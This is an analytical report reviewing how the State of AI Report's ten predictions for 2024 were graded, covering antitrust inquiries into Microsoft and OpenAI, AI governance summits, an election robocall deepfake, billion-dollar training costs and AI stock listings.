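# The State of AI Report's ten predictions for 2024 and how they turned out

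## The ten predictions and their official grades

The State of AI Report is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence, published as a slide deck. Nathan Benaich launched it in 2018 and still edits it. He runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies. Each edition covers research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Air Street grades them in the next edition.

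The sixth edition came out on 12 October 2023. Benaich produced it with Othmane Sebbouh, Corina Gurau and Alex Chalmers. Ian Hogarth, a co-author in earlier years, was by then leading the UK government's AI safety taskforce, according to *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023). Benaich and Chalmers published the grades in the seventh edition on 10 October 2024. To count, an event had to happen between the two publication dates, the grading window.

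The authors have money in the field they forecast. *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023) declares that they invest in or advise companies whose work the slides cite, and refers readers to Air Street's portfolio page for the names. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) repeats the declaration. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is more specific, naming Wayve, Odyssey and Profluent as investments while describing their results. Air Street also grades its own forecasts, with no outside judge.

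In the list below, generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. GPUs are the chips companies use to train and run most large models, and inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The FTC (the US Federal Trade Commission) and the CMA (the UK Competition and Markets Authority) enforce competition law. Benaich and Chalmers graded the ten predictions as follows, with YES for a hit, ~ for a partial hit and NO for a miss.

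| No. | Prediction, October 2023 | Official grade | Reason, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Hollywood-grade production makes use of generative AI for visual effects | YES | Such effects appeared, "largely badly", in Netflix and HBO productions |
| 2 | A generative AI media company comes under investigation for misuse during the 2024 US election | ~ | "Not yet, but there's still time" |
| 3 | Self-improving AI agents crush the state of the art in a complex environment (e.g. a big-budget game, tool use, science) | NO | Not yet, despite promising work |
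| 4 | The market for tech stock listings thaws, and at least one AI-focused company, such as Databricks, has a major listing | ~ | Most firms are still waiting, but the chip maker Cerebras has filed to list |
| 5 | In the generative AI scaling craze, a group spends >$1B to train a single large-scale model | NO | Not quite yet; give it another year |
| 6 | The FTC or the CMA investigates the Microsoft/OpenAI deal on competition grounds | YES | Both regulators are investigating |
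| 7 | We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments | YES | Commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits remain voluntary and high-level |
| 8 | Financial institutions launch GPU debt funds to replace venture capital equity for compute funding | NO | Rumours of GPUs in exchange for equity, but no debt |
| 9 | An AI-generated song reaches the Billboard Hot 100 Top 10 or the Spotify Top Hits 2024 | YES | "Heart on My Sleeve" had already done it; another song reached no. 27 in Germany |
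| 10 | With inference use and costs growing, a large AI company (such as OpenAI) acquires an inference-focused AI chip company | YES | OpenAI's Sam Altman is reportedly raising money to do this; Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build their own chips |

Just before the report's publication, Perrigo listed another prediction, that problems of enforcement and interpretation would keep the EU's AI Act from becoming a widely adopted model for regulation. Air Street presumably dropped it late, because it is not on the released slide, which is the authoritative version.

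### How far the list meets Air Street's own rules

Air Street later set out its grading rules in an audit of its forecasts (State of AI Report, 2026). Each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline so that it can be checked within about a year. Air Street grades a prediction "partial" if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition, because the event was a different size than predicted, a different actor drove the trend, or the numbers approached a threshold without crossing it. Air Street also promises not to edit a prediction's wording after publication or change a verdict without disclosing it.

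Only two of the ten predictions have a numerical threshold that could settle them. Prediction 5 requires spending of more than $1 billion on one model, and prediction 9 requires a top-ten place on the US singles chart or a place on a named Spotify list. Prediction 4 requires "at least one" major listing, but the result depends on what counts as "major", and nobody set a market value for that.

The other seven have no figure. This matters little for predictions 6 and 10, because a regulator's investigation or a company's acquisition either happens or doesn't. The grades for predictions 1, 3 and 7 depend on the words "Hollywood-grade", "crush" and "limited", which two honest readers could apply differently. Prediction 8 requires that the debt be meant to replace venture capital, and it is hard to tell from a loan why it was made. The grade for prediction 2 depends on what counts as misuse.

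Prediction 7 is also weak because it forecasts that not much will happen. Air Street's own audit warns that predicting "nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) still lists the prediction among Air Street's best.

The slide's heading sets a deadline of twelve months, which does not fit prediction 2. Americans voted on 5 November 2024, 26 days after Benaich and Chalmers published their grades. An investigation during the campaign could have made the prediction a hit by the time they graded it, but it was too early for a miss, so the correct grade was "open". They graded it a partial, although their reason mentions no condition that had been met. They also wrote "not yet" for predictions 3 and 5, but graded both as misses.

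### Prediction 10 and its changed wording

In October 2023 the prediction was that a large AI company "acquires" a maker of inference chips. This almost certainly meant a purchase, since the letter that launched the report summarized the prediction as "Chip acquisitions" (Air Street Press, 2023). A year later Benaich and Chalmers printed it as "acquires or builds" and graded it a hit.

Their evidence does not include an acquisition. Altman was reportedly raising huge sums, which shows intent, and four technology companies "continue to build and improve" their own chips. Those companies were already designing chips when Benaich made the prediction, so much of it was already true on the broader wording. Even that wording fits only loosely, because designing a chip in-house is different from building a chip company.

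SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, announced in July 2024 that it had bought Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips. Of the purchases inside the window, this came closest to satisfying the original text. But SoftBank is a poor match for "a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI)", and Graphcore sold its chips for training as well as for inference. Benaich and Chalmers did not cite the deal as evidence for the official grade. Judged by the original 2023 wording and the facts on the grading date, the prediction is therefore a miss. A generous grader could argue for a partial because the prediction got the trend right but the actor wrong, though a hit would be hard to justify.

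The best-known later deal would not have fulfilled the prediction either. In December 2025 Groq, which designs inference chips, announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and was hiring its founder and other staff. Groq remained a separate company, and Nvidia, the dominant seller of GPUs, is hardly the kind of buyer that the example of OpenAI suggests.

Air Street has since disclosed the change. Its current scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), notes that the 2024 deck broadened prediction 10 to "acquires or builds". But the scorecard still uses the broader version and still grades it a hit. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against editing, and with the *State of AI Report 2024* web page, where Benaich (2024) defends original thresholds as a guard against "a broader claim that is easier to satisfy after the fact". Air Street did restore the 2023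 text in a more trivial case, prediction 4, where the 2024 slide had replaced "Databricks" with "DBRX", the name of a Databricks model.

The rewording matters more in light of Air Street's earlier predictions about chip start-ups. In 2021 it predicted that a large technology or chip company would buy one of five named chip start-ups, including Graphcore and Groq, and scored a miss. In 2022 it predicted that a prominent chip start-up would close or sell for less than half its last valuation, and scored another miss. Prediction 10 was its third prediction in three years of a deal or failure among chip start-ups, and the only one it counts as a success. Across the 2018 to 2024 editions, the State of AI Report puts its hardware record at three hits, one partial and four misses, or 44% with half credit for the partial. Counting prediction 10 as a miss would lower that to 31%.

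### The score and its uncertainty

The official grades are five hits, two partials and three misses. The strict rate, which counts only full hits, is 50% (5/10). The half-credit rate, which counts each partial as half a hit, is 60% ((5 + 1)/10).

By Air Street's standards this was an ordinary year. Since 2018 it has graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That gives a strict rate of 48%, counting only hits, and a half-credit rate of 57%, counting each partial as half a hit. The half-credit rate for single editions ranges from 44% for the 2018 forecasts to 75% for those of 2019. The most recent batch, from the 2025 edition, had only two hits but five partials, which lowered the strict rate from 53% to 48% but the half-credit rate only from 59% to 57%. The strength of the record depends a fair amount on how one values partials, which the State of AI Report itself advises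 readers to treat "with appropriate suspicion".

Correcting only prediction 10, to a miss, leaves the 2023 list with four hits, two partials and four misses. That is a success rate of 40% if only hits count, or 50% if partials get half credit. Under the generous reading, SoftBank's purchase also counts as a partial, which raises the second rate to 55%. Across all 69 forecasts, treating prediction 10 as a miss moves the two rates only to 46% and 56%.

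Ten outcomes are too few to measure skill well, since a single grade can shift the year's strict rate by ten points. If every prediction has the same chance of coming true and the outcomes are independent, a forecaster with a true rate of 19% would still get five or more hits out of ten about one time in forty, and one with a true rate of 81% would get five or fewer about as often. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 19% to 81%, which covers nearly everything from poor to excellent. The 69 forecasts narrow it to roughly 36% to 60%. Assuming independence probably makes both intervals too narrow, since predictions 4, 5, 8 and 10 all depended to some degree on how freely money flowed into AI.

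Even over a longer record, a hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Getting half right is impressive if they were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties. Air Street argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are of unlikely events. This seems fair for the billion-dollar training run, but less so for limited progress on global governance. The 2023 list gave no probabilities, so readers can't check how likely Air Street thought each prediction was.

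If the predictions had come with probabilities, they could be graded with the usual method, the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a lower average is better. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected probabilities for Air Street's 2025 list, and the estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro implied about 3.1 correct predictions out of ten. Air Street later awarded two hits and five partials, for a total of 2 if only hits count, which is below 3.1, or 4.5 if partials get half credit, which is above it.

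Reviewing the 2023 list, Air Street Press (2024) wrote that it had overestimated how quickly some research would prove out and had done better on industry and policy. The official grades support this for research, where predictions 3 and 5 were both misses, and for policy, where predictions 2, 6 and 7 earned two hits and a partial. The evidence is weaker for business deals, with a partial for stock listings, a miss for GPU debt, and the disputed hit on prediction 10.

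### Whether to trust the self-grading

Prediction 10 is a reason for caution, but outsiders who looked at the next year's grades thought Air Street had been hard on itself. In Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), it claimed five out of ten for its 2024 predictions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, considered several of the misses borderline and would not have objected to a score of seven or eight. Mowshowitz called the grading "tough but fair", though he would have marked Air Street down for claiming seven. He then opened prediction markets on the 2025 list and used Air Street's own verdict to settle them, which shows more confidence in its grading than his compliment does.

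Both men were judging a different set of predictions, so their view cannot settle any grade on the 2023 list, but it does make it less likely that Air Street habitually inflates its grades. A grade on the 2025 list also makes this less likely. In *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a reviewer at the education company DeepLearning.AI thought the predictions on that list were mostly "matters of course", and gave as an example the forecast that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. A year later, Air Street graded that forecast a miss.

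## Judging the calls on elections, antitrust and global rules

Air Street believed it had forecast policy better than research. That belief rests on predictions 2, 6 and 7, which all concern what public authorities would do about AI.

### Prediction 6: an investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI

The State of AI Report predicted that the FTC or the CMA would investigate the Microsoft/OpenAI deal on competition grounds. An investigation by either regulator would make the prediction correct, even if it found nothing wrong. The partnership began in 2019. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion over five years, $10 billion of it in January 2023. It also received an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power.

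The grade depends on the meaning of "investigate", because competition authorities usually proceed in steps. They first gather information through informal talks with rivals or a public request for comments. They may then run a market study, which examines how a market works without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If a particular company or deal worries them, they open a formal investigation. For a UK merger, this is a "phase 1" inquiry with a statutory deadline, which can lead to a longer phase 2. In the US, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena. The last step is enforcement, when the authority blocks a deal, obtains changes to it or goes to court.

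The CMA took the lowest of these steps on 8 December 2023. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2023), it invited comment on whether the partnership had become a "relevant merger situation", the legal condition for reviewing a deal. The CMA described this as information-gathering "in advance of any decision to launch a phase 1 investigation". On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Makes Preliminary Antitrust Queries Into Microsoft-OpenAI* (2023) cited an unnamed source who said the FTC was also asking questions but had not opened a formal investigation.

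On 25 January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) of its founding statute to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to hand over information about their partnerships, including any analysis of the effect on competition. The companies had 45 days to respond. The orders were compulsory, but section 6(b) allows studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, and FTC staff later called this one a "market study".

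In June 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce US competition law, divided antitrust oversight of the AI industry between them. The FTC would take the lead on Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *U.S. clears way for antitrust inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI*. The arrangement cleared the way for a formal investigation but did not open one.

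On a strict reading, the prediction failed. On 27 November, seven weeks after Benaich and Chalmers published their grades, Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC had opened a formal antitrust investigation of Microsoft. The CMA launched its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025, almost five months after the grades were published. The FTC's own staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the CMA's invitation as a step before "any formal investigation".

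The looser reading is still the better one. The prediction did not say "formally", and in ordinary English a regulator that compels companies to explain a deal is investigating it. Fortune (2024) described the January orders as US antitrust enforcers "opening an investigation". Stronger evidence comes from the CMA itself, which wrote in the summary of its final decision, also titled *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, that it "opened its investigation on 8 December 2023". The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut*, also counts 15 months of investigation.

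The timetable supports this. According to the case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA announced its decision on 5 March 2025, one day after the formal launch. By then it had questioned both companies and read their internal documents, so it did nearly all the work before the formal stage, much of it probably during the grading window.

The official grade of a hit therefore fits. Benaich and Chalmers justified it by saying that both regulators "are investigating", which was an imprecise description of the FTC's study. Air Street has since been more careful in *The Calls We Got Right*, which says that the CMA had begun "examining" the partnership and that the FTC had issued orders.

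Luck played some part in the British review, because it followed events that Air Street could hardly have foreseen in October 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and took him back four days later. Microsoft may have helped to secure his return, and the CMA opened its review because it suspected that Microsoft had gained more control over OpenAI. The FTC's interest depended less on these events, since its orders also covered Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Its study alone would probably have been enough for a hit, though a weaker one.

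#### What the regulators concluded

The FTC (2025) released its staff report on 17 January 2025. Staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or exercise control. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers they also compete with. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

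The CMA's decision was about jurisdiction. UK merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from actual control of it, and the CMA can review a deal when an investor moves from the first to the second. It believed Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained control.

The CMA decided that it had not, and that the partnership "in its current form" was therefore outside its powers. One reason was that the companies had renegotiated in January 2025, which left OpenAI freer to get computing power elsewhere. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

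The FTC's formal investigation has lasted longer. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that it covers much of Microsoft's business, but that about a third of the questions in the FTC's first demand concerned AI. FTC staff wanted to know whether Microsoft had cut its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a competitor. They also examined whether the two companies had structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger review. The investigation would have satisfied even the strict reading of the prediction if it had begun in time.

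By February 2026 the FTC had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The demands dealt mainly with software licensing and Microsoft's bundling of AI and security tools into Windows and Office. The FTC had not decided whether to bring a case.

In May 2026 the CMA also began considering whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct. On 16 October it proposed doing so, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), and it must decide by 13 February 2027. That case is separate from the OpenAI partnership and does not affect the grade.

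### Prediction 7: limited progress on global governance

Air Street predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". This would have been wrong only if governments had reached a global agreement that was binding or at least detailed. Benaich and Chalmers marked the prediction as correct, citing two summits.

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks and developing policies. The declaration set no rules or penalties.

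At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. These promises were more than "high-level", but they were voluntary. The companies chose their own thresholds, and some missed the deadline for publishing a framework without any penalty. Governments at Seoul agreed only to work towards shared thresholds.

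The best evidence against the grade is a treaty that Benaich and Chalmers did not mention. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, five weeks before they published. It was the first international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding. The first signatories included the US and Israel, which are outside Europe, as well as the UK and the EU. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies for people whose rights it violates.

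Formally, the convention goes beyond voluntary commitments, but its reach is modest. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including most AI developers, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The parties report to one another at a conference, and no court enforces the treaty.

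A treaty also binds only the countries that ratify it. This one needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and on the grading date it had none. A year later more countries had signed, including Canada and Japan, but it was still not in force. Neither China nor India had signed.

Two other developments in this period also fall short. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is binding and detailed, and it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. But it is the law of one bloc, so it is reasonable not to count it as global. In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, its first devoted to AI. In September world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, also non-binding, which called for new UN bodies on AI.

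The prediction still counts as a hit, since one unratified treaty with wide exemptions is compatible with "limited progress". The verdict would be more convincing if Benaich and Chalmers had discussed the treaty. In its later defence, Air Street also leaves it out and argues that the summits produced "no binding global enforcement regime". That standard is much easier for the forecaster to meet than the original wording, because governments could make a good deal of progress, for example by bringing a strong treaty into force, without setting up a global enforcer.

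The prediction was also easy. Countries rarely negotiate and ratify a treaty within twelve months, and the Council of Europe had already spent more than a year on its draft when Air Street made the forecast. A well-informed reader in October 2023 might have put the chance of limited progress at 90%. On that estimate, the correct prediction raises the list's score only 0.1 points above what the reader would have expected.

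Later events have further supported the prediction. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK refused. The declaration from the Delhi summit a year later had wider support, including from the US and China, but it was also voluntary.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel is meant to summarize evidence and the dialogue to let governments compare policies, but neither can make rules. If Air Street had repeated prediction 7 in 2024 and 2025, it would probably have scored two more hits.

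### Prediction 2: an election investigation of an AI company

Prediction 2 was that a generative AI media company would be investigated for misuse during the 2024 US election. The investigation had to target the company itself, so investigating someone who misused its tool would not be enough.

An almost ideal test of the prediction came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice imitating President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning it. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of the plan. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him to make the recording and that he had used software from ElevenLabs, an AI voice-cloning company of the kind the prediction describes.

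The authorities pursued the people who had ordered and carried the calls:

| Target | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Commissioned the calls | $6 million federal fine in September 2024; a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025 |
| Lingo Telecom | Transmitted the calls | $1 million settlement with the federal regulator in August 2024 |
| Life Corporation | Telemarketing company that New Hampshire linked to the calls | State investigation and an order to stop breaking election law |
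| ElevenLabs | Made the voice tool | No publicly announced investigation; it reportedly suspended the user's account |

The federal regulator was the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees telephone networks. Its powers help to explain why it acted against callers and telephone companies but not ElevenLabs. US law already restricted robocalls and faked caller numbers, which gave the commission clear grounds to act. In February 2024 it also ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the robocall law, which again made callers responsible. No comparable federal law made the supplier of a voice tool responsible for a customer's election fraud. When the League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued over the calls in March 2024, it too named Kramer and the two telephone companies but not ElevenLabs.

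The closest thing to an official inquiry elsewhere was a request to correct Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for getting on the ballot had passed in several states. Five state election chiefs wrote to Musk about this in August, and xAI began directing users to an official voting site. The problem was the chatbot's own error, not someone's misuse of it. The FTC had an open investigation of OpenAI, but Fortune (2024) describes that as a consumer protection case, and it began in 2023, before Air Street made the prediction.

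One reason for the lack of investigations may be that AI fakes did less damage than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms that year. Neither figure suggests that fakes had a decisive effect, but both cover only material that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence about private messages or how many votes fakes changed.

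Benaich and Chalmers reached a similar view before Americans voted. Their 2024 report concluded that fears of AI disrupting the year's elections had "proved unfounded", in the words of the summary *A Year of Contending Forces*. That conclusion fits poorly with the half credit they gave prediction 2 in the same report.

In late 2026, the State of AI Report scorecard still lists the prediction as a partial because "there's still time", though the election is long over. The scorecard probably reproduces each verdict as first published, but Air Street could correct the grade and add a note, as it did for the wording of prediction 10.

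The grade should change from partial to miss. AI misuse did lead to investigations, but of a different target, and the target was the substance of the prediction. Without it, the prediction is only that someone would misuse AI during an election and get into trouble for it, which few people doubted in October 2023. Air Street's later definition allows half credit when "a different actor" drives the trend, but that is a weak argument for a partial here. Changing this grade alone would lower the half-credit rate for the 2023 list to 55% and leave the strict rate as it is.

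## Judging the calls on the $1 billion training run, stock listings and GPU debt

Predictions 4, 5 and 8 were about who would sell shares, who would spend on AI and who would lend money. Air Street has a poor record of forecasting investment. The State of AI Report classes four of its forecasts from the 2018 to 2024 editions as investment, including predictions 4 and 8. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, the four score 38%, which ties investment with geopolitics as Air Street's weakest subject. Air Street classes prediction 5 as research, though it was also about spending.

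### Prediction 5: a $1 billion training run

Air Street predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion "to train a single large-scale model". The figure looks precise, but the answer depends on which costs one includes. The narrowest measure covers only the chip time for the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished model. A developer that rents its chips pays:

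cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

A developer that owns its chips can get a comparable figure by spreading their purchase price over their useful life and counting only the share used by the training run.

Meta published enough data to estimate the training cost of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model, which it released in July 2024. The final run took 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip at the time. At a typical rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost $77 million. Meta used about 16,000 chips, so the run would have lasted about 80 days without interruptions. AgentWiki lists a higher estimate of about $170 million, which is still only about a sixth of the $1 billion threshold.

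At the same price, $1 billion buys 400 million GPU-hours, or 13 runs like Meta's. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take about 167 days to use them. The first publicly known cluster of that size belonged to Musk's xAI, which said it began training there on 22 July 2024, 80 days before the grading date. If every chip had worked on one model the whole time, xAI would have used about $480 million of computing. A company could have combined several data centres for a larger run, so this doesn't quite prove that nobody reached $1 billion.

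Broader measures give very different answers:

| Costs included | Example from the period | Rough amount | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time for the final run | Llama 3.1 405B at $2.50 an hour | $77 million | No |
| Chips, staff and energy | The same model, if chips were 47% of the total | $164 million | No |
| Purchase price of the chips | xAI's 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each | $3 billion | Yes |
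| A laboratory's research computing for a year | OpenAI in 2024 | $5 billion | Yes |

The 47% is the low end of a range from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. It found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Including staff therefore at most roughly doubles the cost, and the prediction would still have been wrong.

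Counting the cluster's purchase price would have brought the total to $1 billion, but that stretches the prediction's wording. A company keeps its cluster after the run and uses it for other models, so the whole price isn't the cost of "a single" model. A year's research budget is a worse fit, since it covers many models and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion, or $500 million, went to the final runs of released models. Together, those runs cost half of what Air Street had predicted for one. Failed runs and experiments that served only one model are the hardest case, because it would be fair to include them but companies rarely publish their costs.

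#### What people believed in 2024

Epoch's researchers published the most careful estimates of the time in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They multiplied the chip-hours of each final training run by the depreciated cost of the hardware, added 23% for the network connecting the chips, and then added the cost of energy. They estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million by this method. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

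Across 45 leading models, Epoch AI found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, or 2.5-fold when estimated from cloud rental prices. If the trend continued, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Reaching that figure from GPT-4's $40 million meant a 25-fold rise, which would take about 3.7 years at 2.4-fold a year, or until late 2026. Air Street's prediction required the same rise in 19 months. Fortune (2024) reported a faster projection from Epoch, of $140 billion by 2030, but Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

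The heads of AI labs gave higher numbers. OpenAI's Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that models then in training, for release later that year or early the next, cost closer to $1 billion. In a November interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, covered in Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development*, he guessed that most leading companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three.

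That range runs from about $300 million to $3 billion, so it doesn't settle the question, and Amodei didn't say which costs he meant. In January 2025 he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released during the grading window, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On the day Air Street graded the prediction a miss, Air Street Press also wrote that training runs were beginning to cost "hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions".

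In mid-December 2024, bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction website, gave a 73% chance to none in the market *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?*, 16% to one or two, and about 11% to three or more. Unlike the narrow measure, the market's rules counted spending on staff and data, but they excluded runs that did not finish in 2024. Participants also complained that nobody outside the laboratories could check the answer. The 73% is therefore only modest evidence that the prediction missed.

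The amount of computation used to train released models is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its dataset to use more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, and at the same efficiency $1 billion would have bought nearly 5 × 10^26. No model in the dataset from the grading window used more than about a fifth of that. An unreleased model could be an exception, but the official grade, a miss, is very probably right.

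#### Whether events have overtaken the miss

Air Street now describes the miss as "overtaken by events", but doesn't name a $1 billion run. The highest estimate with a published method for a named model appears to be Epoch AI's for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours. It calculated the cost first from rental rates of about $2 an hour and then from hardware depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip time, which rests on vague statements by xAI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

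No training run in a chart of Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026 reaches $1 billion either. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the most expensive known run at "hundreds of millions" of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch's database covers only some models, and a lab can keep an expensive run out of it by disclosing nothing.

The cost of each training run has also grown less steadily than total spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even as its research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

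By late 2026 the largest laboratories could easily afford a billion-dollar run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research, and final runs took 10% of the research share as at OpenAI in 2024, final runs would cost about $2 billion a year. That could mean one run above the $1 billion threshold or several below it. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment maker Cisco, has put the cost of training a leading model at $3 billion to $5 billion, but *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, an item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives neither a model nor a method for his figure.

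Air Street is probably right that someone has now spent $1 billion on a model, but it has not shown this. As of December 2026, no named model seems to have a credible public cost estimate above that amount.

### Prediction 4: a thaw in stock listings

Prediction 4 was that the market for technology listings, in which companies first sell their shares to the public on a stock exchange, would recover. It also required a major listing by at least one AI-focused company, such as the data and AI company Databricks.

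Benaich and Chalmers gave half credit because Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, had filed to go public. It announced the filing on 30 September 2024, ten days before the grades came out, according to *Cerebras hopes planned IPO will supercharge its race against Nvidia* (Goldman, 2024). A US national security review of an investment by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, then held up the listing, and Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025 without having listed.

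The stock listings of Astera Labs and Tempus AI were better evidence. Astera, which makes chips that move data between processors in AI data centres, listed on Nasdaq in March 2024. It raised $713 million at a valuation of about $5.5 billion, and its shares rose 72% on the first day. Tempus AI followed in June, raising about $411 million at a valuation of about $6 billion.

Astera fits the description "AI-focused" better than Tempus, since investors wanted its shares mainly because of demand for AI servers. Tempus uses AI to analyse medical data, but it earned most of its revenue from genetic tests and had added "AI" to its name only the year before. It is harder to say whether either listing was "major". Both were large for a weak year, but investors had valued Databricks at $43 billion in September 2023, about eight times as much as Astera.

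The IPO market also thawed only partly. Reddit and the data security company Rubrik each raised about $750 million in the spring of 2024, but Air Street Press still called the market "frigid" that October. "Partial" is therefore the right grade, though Astera is a much better reason for it than Cerebras. On a generous reading of "major", the prediction could even have been graded a hit.

The listings that Air Street had in mind came later:

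| Company | Business | Listed | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out GPUs | March 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Z.ai | Chinese model developer | January 2026 | About $560 million |
| MiniMax | Chinese model developer | January 2026 | About $620 million |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and, since its merger with xAI, AI models | June 2026 | $75 billion |
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude models | November 2026 | $81.3 billion |

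CoreWeave would have settled the prediction about listings if it had gone public six months earlier. It was worth about $23 billion at its offer price and was clearly an AI company. The market was still nervous, and CoreWeave had to sell fewer shares than planned, at a lower price. By late 2026 that nervousness had gone. Anthropic's listing was the largest ever, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported, and raised more than a hundred times as much as Astera's. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

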